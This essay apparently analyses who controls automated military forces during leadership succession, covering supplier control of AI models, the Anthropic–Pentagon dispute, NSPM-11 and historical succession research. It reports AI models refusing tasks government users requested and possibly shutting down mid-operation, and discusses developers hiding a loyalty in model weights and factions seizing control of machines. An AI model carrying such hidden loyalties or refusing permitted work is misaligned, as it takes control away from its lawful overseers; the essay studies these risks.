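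Governments can limit what any one supplier can do by buying military AI from several, as Forethought recommends. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes treating each supplier's model as a replaceable part. State-owned software would send tasks to the models, apply limits to their output and keep the logs. The state would decide when to install a new version and could return to an old one. The paper suggests asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

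The paper's argument is conceptual and concerns protecting the state from its suppliers. Within the state, whoever runs the shared layer would have root authority over every supplier's machines. Without a shared layer, rival factions might each gain control of part of the force and use it against the others. Using several suppliers also requires several sets of spare parts and gives several teams of engineers access.

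Published fingerprints let outsiders check which software the machines are running. Each fingerprint is a hash, a number computed from an approved file that changes if anyone alters even one weight in a model. A chip in each machine computes the fingerprint when the machine starts and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Committee members could compare the fingerprints of the machines outside their own doors with the published list. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and every urgent repair would have to wait for a new entry on the list. Foreign enemies who could read the machines' reports would learn which machines still lacked the latest fix. A matching fingerprint shows only that a machine is running the approved file, and a developer could have hidden a loyalty in that file before anyone approved it.

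Another restraint is to delay each change and notify everyone it affects. With a delay of 30 days, the interior minister's colleagues would learn about the spare cards a month before he could use them. In Kazakhstan, the same delay would have kept machines bound to Nazarbayev from accepting Tokayev's order until early February 2022, long after the crisis of 5 January. This would have stopped a usurper, but it would also have left a lawful successor without a force during a riot. Designers could add a faster route for emergencies, but plotters would try to use it. Designers would also have to decide who could cancel a change during the waiting period. If any one member could, each would have a veto over repairs to the rule. If it took five, a minority would be warned of a change but unable to stop it.

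Finally, designers can make a rule impossible to change by burning it into a chip together with a public key. No bribed engineer or frightened registrar could then alter it through an update. But if the matching private key were lost, or a quantum computer broke the signature scheme, the state would have to replace the chip in every machine. Any mistake in the rule would also be permanent. And a faction that controlled a factory could build new machines with a different rule, so the original rule would hold only as long as the old machines mattered.

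For the committee in the example, the most useful restraint is probably to require as many approvals for enrolling credentials or changing software as for detaining a member, and to delay both kinds of change by a few days. That would prevent the trick with the spare cards, though repairs would be moderately slower. An unchangeable rule seems a poor choice for a force that has to outlast several committees.

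### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best public evidence on how much influence a supplier can keep comes from the United States. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

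Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and that Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from the company posed a supply-chain risk to national security. The determination barred the military and its contractors from using Claude.

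Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court asked both sides whether and how the company could "affect the functioning" of its models before or after delivering them or their updates, which is the question of root authority applied to a supplier.

At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first.

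On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The judges noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority held that it was for the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

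Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

A supplier can train restrictions into a model before delivery or interfere with the model later. The military can test for built-in restrictions before relying on the model, and they stay the same until somebody changes the version. An update or a withdrawal of service can come at any time, including in the middle of an operation. The refusals that Stanciuc describes came from built-in restrictions, while the judges treated a shutdown during an operation as something that might happen, not something that had. Either kind of influence would matter in a succession.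 A built-in refusal lets the supplier block certain orders in advance, without knowing who will give them.

The legal position is unsettled. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down that designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. After losing the September case, Anthropic said it was considering options including a review by the full appeals court, according to Reuters.

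### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the case was before the court. It requires the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American personnel depend on, unless the federal government knows and approves. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Agencies must also prepare to adopt the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers.

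Agencies can meet the first requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can deter a company from disabling a model, but the company may still be able to do it. Moving the model onto government hardware would be a stronger safeguard, although Nichols points out that a unit would also lose its models if it were cut off from a government data centre. He argues that agents running on a vendor's servers answer to both the unit and the vendor, when only one of them can be the commander.

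Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assess the policy in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the supplier clause as a ban on "kill switches". He thinks the clause settles, on the government's terms, who controls a system once the military has it. But the memorandum leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He welcomes the emphasis on human accountability, but says accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

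The provision closest to an authorization rule concerns autonomous weapons. The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, partly to ensure that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. "Succession" here means the line of command from the president down through the ranks. This amounts to binding the systems to an office, with proper designation and a lawful objective as extra conditions. The definition doesn't specify who decides whether an order meets those conditions.

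Nichols objects to the word "respect", which he thinks implies a choice between following a rule and breaking it. A program that only checks signatures has no such choice, so the requirement matters mainly for trained models. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be *steerable*, and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives. Anyone with this ability can change whose orders a model accepts, and the definition does not reserve it for any particular office.

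The deadline for the new directive passed in early September 2026, and no revised text was publicly known by early December. The latest public version, from January 2023, requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A similar exclusion in a single-party state would leave out much of the hypothetical force, including its cameras, its checkpoint software and the locks on the compound's doors. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition, under which software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself count as a weapon system.

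Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would move root authority over those rules from the defence secretary, who can rewrite a directive, to Congress, which would have to pass an act to change them. Flaws in the rules would then take longer to fix.

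The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials plan to consult Congress on giving the command its own powers to buy equipment. They write in the memo that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A single headquarters can find and fix faults faster than several services with different systems, but it also brings the work of building, maintaining and directing the machines closer to one person, which Forethought advises against.

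### When the party can command the supplier

Much of the supplier policy would be unnecessary in a single-party state. The party can tell a domestic company to remove a restriction, and replace its managers if they refuse, without an independent court standing in the way. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it was still able to refuse publicly, sue the government and win one of its two cases. A company without independent courts to protect it could hardly restrain a ruler through its terms of use.

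The technical dependence remains, because engineers who can update a model have the same access under any form of government. The party's power over its suppliers makes this access more dangerous in a succession, because the more readily a company obeys the party in normal times, the easier it is for one faction to use it when the party is divided. On the night of the leader's death, the security minister could call the head of the company that maintains the compound's machines and demand an emergency update in the party's name. An hour later, the premier could demand that he withdraw it. No court could tell him which of them was entitled to give the order, and he could be imprisoned for refusing either.

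A rule modelled on the American memorandum would require the state's approval for any change to the machines. That works while everyone agrees who speaks for the state. If the six survivors had split three against three, each group could have claimed the authority to give that approval, and the company's engineers would in effect have chosen between them.

A smaller single-party state might buy its automated force abroad. The foreign supplier, or its government, could then influence the succession by withholding an update from one side. If the state ran openly available models on its own computers, it would avoid the risk of a remote shutdown, but it would still need chips, spare parts and people who can repair the software.

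China's military already divides some of the relevant work among bodies that all answer to the Central Military Commission and, through the chairman responsibility system, to Xi. The commission's Equipment Development Department oversees weapons procurement, its Political Work Department handles officers' appointments, and the Information Support Force, created in April 2024, runs networks. Li Shangfu, who had run the equipment department, and Miao Hua, who ran the political one, were both later purged. Dividing the work among separate custodians does little to restrain a leader who can remove each of them in turn, although he may run short of people who know how the systems work.

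The principle that the party commands the army rules out giving a manufacturer the final say, but it doesn't determine which of these bodies should enrol a new commander's key if the chairman is dead.

Nichols writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders Xi Jinping no longer trusts. He makes this claim in one sentence of an article about American forces, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, Xi would still have to trust the people who train, update and repair the software, and few leaders could check that work themselves.

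## Which rule rulers and their colleagues would choose

In choosing an authorization rule, a ruler wants machines that will protect him while he lives. His colleagues want protection from him and from one another, and some of them are already planning for what happens after he dies. There is no public record of a ruling party debating which rule to adopt, so the best guide to what they would choose is how kings and dictators have arranged their successions.

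### The crown-prince problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the crown-prince problem, in which a ruler who names a successor creates a rival. The heir's position brings him resources and allies, and he has reason to seize power early, since he may die before the ruler or fall out of favour. Anyone with a grievance against the ruler also knows whom to rally around.

A ruler who names no heir is also in danger. Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect rewards, and an old ruler without an heir can't promise any after his death. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. Supporters who expect a fight over the succession prepare for it, and some may start it before the ruler dies. A ruler who chooses an heir must decide how much power to give him. In the model in *Last step to the throne*, a powerful heir makes the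 transition smoother but may try to take power early.

The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1987 that hereditary monarchies had found a solution to this problem. An eldest son is usually a generation younger than the king, so unlike a brother or a general of the king's own age, he can wait for his father to die and still expect a long reign.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, points out that naming a successor also shows everyone who was passed over that they have lost, and a coup may then be their only route to power. In 2017 Robert Mugabe, the president of Zimbabwe, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, so that his own wife, Grace, could succeed him. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who replaced Mugabe as president.

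A ruler who binds an automated force to himself and enrols no heir avoids creating a crown prince, but his supporters have nobody to gather behind when he dies. For two centuries the Ottoman Empire had no formal succession rule. When a sultan died, his sons raced to the capital from the provinces they governed, and the winner had the others murdered. Rivals would similarly race to seize the device a dead leader had used to sign orders to the force.

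Enrolling an heir's key makes it harder for the heir to stage a coup, but it gives him more reason to murder the ruler. A crown prince becomes a threat by winning over officers while the ruler is alive, and he can't win over machines that obey only the ruler. Once the ruler is dead, however, the machines obey the heir, so he doesn't have to persuade any officers.

Under office binding, a deputy who takes over automatically is in effect a crown prince. If a larger body has to elect the next leader, there is no crown prince, but supporters don't know whom to back. Collective binding reassures colleagues more than either arrangement, because their approvals still count after the leader dies and no one person inherits control of the force. But it also means that enough colleagues could combine against the ruler at any point in his rule, not only when he is old.

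### Heirs and depositions in European monarchies

The best statistical evidence on heirs comes from a period when rulers openly declared their succession rules. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts that a monarch's death could set off civil and international war. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and compared three rules. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under election, the leading families chose the successor, usually from within the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother.

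| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

The count of depositions includes murders, forced abdications and deaths in civil wars. To allow for changes over time, Kokkonen and Sundell used a Cox model, which estimates the risk that a monarch still on the throne will be deposed at a given moment. The risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 63% lower after they controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

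Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within each of the 12 states that changed their succession rule. A ruler's risk of being deposed was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority as under election. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age.

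Some of their other results are weaker. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did. This is only weak support for Tullock, because rebels who overthrow a king seldom hand the crown to his son, so the overthrow may have determined who succeeded him. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if it had produced a successor who survived his first year. This excludes laws that existed only on paper, but also any that failed immediately.

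Primogeniture at first made foreign conquerors more likely to depose a monarch, perhaps because it put inexperienced people on the throne. It became an advantage only after two or three centuries. The same researchers later studied 27 monarchies and found fewer civil wars at successions under primogeniture, as summarised in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*.

Most ruling parties can't copy the arrangement. Their heirs tend to be senior colleagues, who resemble a king's brothers more than his sons. Mao turned on two such heirs. Liu Shaoqi died in detention in 1969, and Lin Biao died in a plane crash while fleeing the country in 1971.

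### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

Studies of modern dictatorships mostly find that succession rules help. In *Countering Coups*, Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein find that dictators with institutionalised succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that some members of the elite gain more by waiting their turn than by plotting, which makes it harder to assemble a conspiracy. They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on variation in the rules that doesn't depend on the risk of a coup. Coups account for about a third of leaders' exits in autocracies, according to figures from Frantz and Stein cited in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*.

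Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice-president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Meng argues that a vice-president controls resources that deter challengers, whereas naming somebody without a power base does little good. An earlier version, presented at the New Economic School, used global data from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. If that is right, a single-party state can't rely on the party alone to manage the transfer.

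Sharman challenges the usual interpretation of these findings, arguing that the rulers who name successors may be those who already feel safe, so the stability may precede the rule rather than result from it. Mugabe created Zimbabwe's vice-presidency in 1987, when he was at the height of his power and had just absorbed the main opposition party.

To test this, Sharman trained a machine-learning model on 23 variables, such as the leader's age and national income, to estimate the risk of a successful coup in each country and year. Sharman then checked whether countries had vice-presidents when that risk was high. Across 2,283 country-years between 1961 and 2006, when coup risk was ten percentage points higher, the chance of having a vice-president was 3.8 to 5.5 points lower. Countries had a vice-president in only a fifth of those country-years.

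This is a reason to be cautious about the size of the benefit, but it does not prove that there is none. Coup risk alone explained only about 1% of the variation within countries. One of Sharman's examples is also ambiguous. El Salvador's junta suspended the vice-presidency after its 1979 coup, as new juntas often do with old offices, so the coup could explain both the missing vice-president and the high estimated risk that followed. The test also provides little evidence about communist states, because Sharman classifies leaders who rule through a party post, such as general secretary, as having no vice-president.

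Few dictators name a successor, which suggests that doing so does not make them much safer. Lee (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, an undergraduate thesis, finds formal successors in only about 21% of cases between 1966 and 2023. Lee argues that appointments usually destabilise a regime because passed-over rivals strike before the heir can consolidate power. The argument rests mainly on a theoretical model, but it fits Mugabe's fall. A place in the line of succession also has no value to officers who intend to abolish the regime, and Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, reports that more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 ended in regime change.

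### Do these findings apply to machines?

People follow a succession rule partly because they expect others to follow it. When everyone at court believes that the eldest son will inherit, opposing him is foolish, so he inherits. An automated force doesn't depend on these expectations, so it would obey a fourteen-year-old heir on the first day even if every minister thought the choice absurd.

That might ease the trade-off between an heir who is too weak to take over and one who is strong enough to seize power early. A ruler could enrol a fourteen-year-old grandson or a retired official with no following, who would be harmless until the ruler died and would then command an army. This would avoid the problem Meng found, that successors without a power base fare badly. However, whoever had custody of the grandson would command the army in practice. Ministers would also have a strong reason to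 act before the ruler died, since afterwards it would be too late.

Machines that carried out every succession rule faithfully would also enforce bad rules that people would have quietly dropped. The historical record is weighted towards rules that elites were willing to accept, because elites overthrew heirs they could not tolerate.

Ambiguity about who will succeed the ruler is harder to reproduce with an automated force. From 1934 to 2000, Mexico's ruling party managed 11 peaceful transfers of the presidency. Each outgoing president chose his successor from the cabinet, but he made it appear that three or four ministers were in contention and told the party his choice as late as he could, so the losers had little time to react. A Mexican president with an automated force could have registered his successor's key at the last moment, but if he had died in his third year, no successor would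 have been registered.

The research findings on heirs' motives should carry over to automated systems, because the heirs would still be human. The estimates of how often coups happen probably won't, because those coups depended on officers choosing sides.

### What each of them would want

A secure ruler has the most to gain from personal binding, and if Sharman is right, he can safely enrol an heir. He might still prefer office binding if he expects to keep the office for life. It gives him the same obedience, looks more respectable, and lets his supporters hope that the system will keep rewarding them after he is gone.

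An ageing ruler has fewer options. The average dictator is now 65, up from 55 in 1950, according to Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. As a ruler weakens, his supporters start to think about who will replace him, so he needs to reassure them about the succession without giving anyone else power while he still rules. He can do this by naming an heir very late. Li, Yu and Zhang cite Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, who chose Nicolás Maduro shortly before dying, which left Maduro little time to build a following.

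The ruler could also combine two rules, so that the machines obey him personally while he lives and the committee after he dies. Each of his colleagues would get a vote at his death, and no single person would inherit control of the machines. The ruler might also want to constrain his successor. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, finds that ageing leaders' efforts to manage the succession restrain the next leader, but only for a while.

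A likely heir wants his claim to be hard to cancel. If his claim is only a key in a personally bound system, the ruler can delete it without telling him. Removing him from a public office attracts attention and gives his friends time to respond, as happened when Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa in Zimbabwe. He would therefore probably favour office binding, with a deputy's post whose holder automatically succeeds the ruler. The worst case for him is a personally bound force that still works when he is dismissed. If Zimbabwe's army had consisted of machines that obeyed Mugabe, Mnangagwa could not have returned with its support.

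Senior colleagues with no prospect of succeeding should prefer collective binding, because it gives them something to bargain with under any leader. They would disagree about how many votes an order should need. On a committee of seven, a member with two reliable allies would want a threshold of five, so that the three of them could block an order, while a member with three allies would prefer four, so that his group could issue orders alone. Members also have to consider that a winning coalition may later turn on them. Officials outside the committee would want a larger body to make the final decision.

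Automation takes bargaining power from security chiefs under every rule. Khrushchev and Deng won partly by making promises to gain the support of the military and security services, according to a summary of Torigian's argument in War on the Rocks. Contenders for power would not need to make such promises to a general whose automated brigade obeys orders by checking their signatures. A security chief would prefer to keep human units. If he can't, he will care less about which rule the party adopts than about whether his ministry issues the credentials, because root authority could restore his bargaining power. He might even argue for personal binding, which would please the ruler and leave his ministry as the custodian of a single key.

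The ruler and his colleagues want different rules, and the outcome depends on who is stronger when they automate. A dominant ruler will get personal binding or an office binding that he controls. Colleagues are likely to get real collective binding only when no one person dominates, as in the months after a leader's death, which is a bad time to design such a system.

### A guarantee the ruler cannot rewrite

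Some bargain may suit both the ruler and his colleagues. Colleagues resist a strong ruler mainly because he can't credibly promise to let them keep their posts, freedom and share of the spoils. Boix and Svolik (2009) describe the threat of rebellion as a crude punishment, and the only one available to a dictator's allies.

Automation could take that threat away. Suppose that a minister will either keep his post or lose everything, and that a rebellion would have a 40% chance of success. He does better to rebel if he thinks the chance that the ruler will spare him is below 40%. If machines that obey the ruler cut the rebellion's chance of success to 5%, he does better to rebel only if he thinks his chance of being spared is below 5%. The ruler can then treat him far worse without provoking a revolt, and the minister can foresee this before the machines arrive.

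The ruler might accept such limits if they also protected him. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that groups with conflicting values could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. They have nations in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a politburo. The ruler would get undisputed command of the army, and each colleague would get a standing rule that the machines never detain him or remove him from his seat without, say, five approvals. Colleagues who felt safe would have less reason to plot against the ruler.

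The guarantee's value depends on whether the ruler can change the rule afterwards. If he can, it is only as reliable as his word, and his colleagues will have given up their own armed men for it. Suppose the minister thinks he has a 70% chance of keeping his post without the bargain. If he assumes that the ruler would purge him given the opportunity, he should accept only if he puts the chance of the ruler managing to change the rule below 30%. He has to estimate that chance for software he probably can't read, maintained by people the ruler may have appointed, and he can't get his bodyguards back if he is wrong.

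The guarantee would also be easier to write for arrests than for a share in governing. A machine can check whether five members approved an arrest, but it can't easily check whether the ruler still consults his colleagues, shares intelligence with them or gives them a fair part of the budget. Deng sidelined the standing committee by not letting it meet, without arresting its members. A trained model might detect this kind of exclusion and object, if neither side had manipulated it.

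The commitment argument works best for a narrow promise about physical safety, made between people of roughly equal strength, that no one person can amend. A ruler who already dominates his colleagues has little reason to offer such a promise. If he offers it while his own appointees run the update servers, it probably gives his colleagues little protection.

### Could AI end succession as a source of change?

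Authoritarian regimes change partly because leaders die and their successors have different views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this need not continue once there is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Medicine might stop people from ageing. Even if it didn't, AI systems would not age, and a regime could store copies in many places so that no accident or assassination destroyed them all. The regime would also no longer need human supporters who might launch a coup or stand aside while one succeeded.

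They claim this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is. It would also require solving alignment. Of the rules a party might adopt, only an extreme form of personal binding would have this effect, with machines that go on serving a ruler who never dies or the stored goals of one who has. Office binding and collective binding both leave people at the top who will eventually be replaced. An heir would have a strong reason to sabotage a system under which he never inherits, and the ruler would need human help to build it.

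The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a great deal would change if rulers stopped dying. Forethought's researchers report that he argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he has given an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged. The Scholar's Stage's *As the Generations Churn* argues that ideas in whole societies also change mainly when new people replace old ones, because most people form their political outlook by the age of 30.

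Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, reached a less alarming estimate. He fitted a Cox model to a database of political leaders and used it to calculate how long authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they did not age. Their average time in power rose by four years, from about twelve. Sandberg told the podcast that few dictators die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

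The two views are less opposed than they look, because Sandberg's average covers every kind of authoritarian leader, including many whom rivals overthrew within a few years. Caplan's cases are unusual. Five of the seven men who led the Soviet Union died in office, as did Mao, if we leave aside Malenkov's brief prominence in 1953. Ageing matters most to rulers who have already dealt with their rivals, and an average can hide a few who would have ruled for centuries without it.

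Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the people who are dangerous to a ruler will remain so. A rough calculation shows how this matters, assuming for simplicity that a ruler faces the same risk of losing power every year. An average of 12 years in power means a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and an average of 16 years without ageing means about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for about 2.1 percentage points. If loyal machines halved the other risks, rulers would last about 19 years on average with ageing and 32 without it. Ending ageing would then add about 13 years instead of four.

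A leader's death rarely brings down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases. Preventing those deaths would therefore have saved few regimes in the short term. But Caplan's argument is about ideology, and a regime can survive its founder and still abandon much of what he wanted. The Soviet and Chinese parties both kept power after Stalin and Mao died, but Stalin's successors closed most of the labour camps and Mao's broke up the communes.
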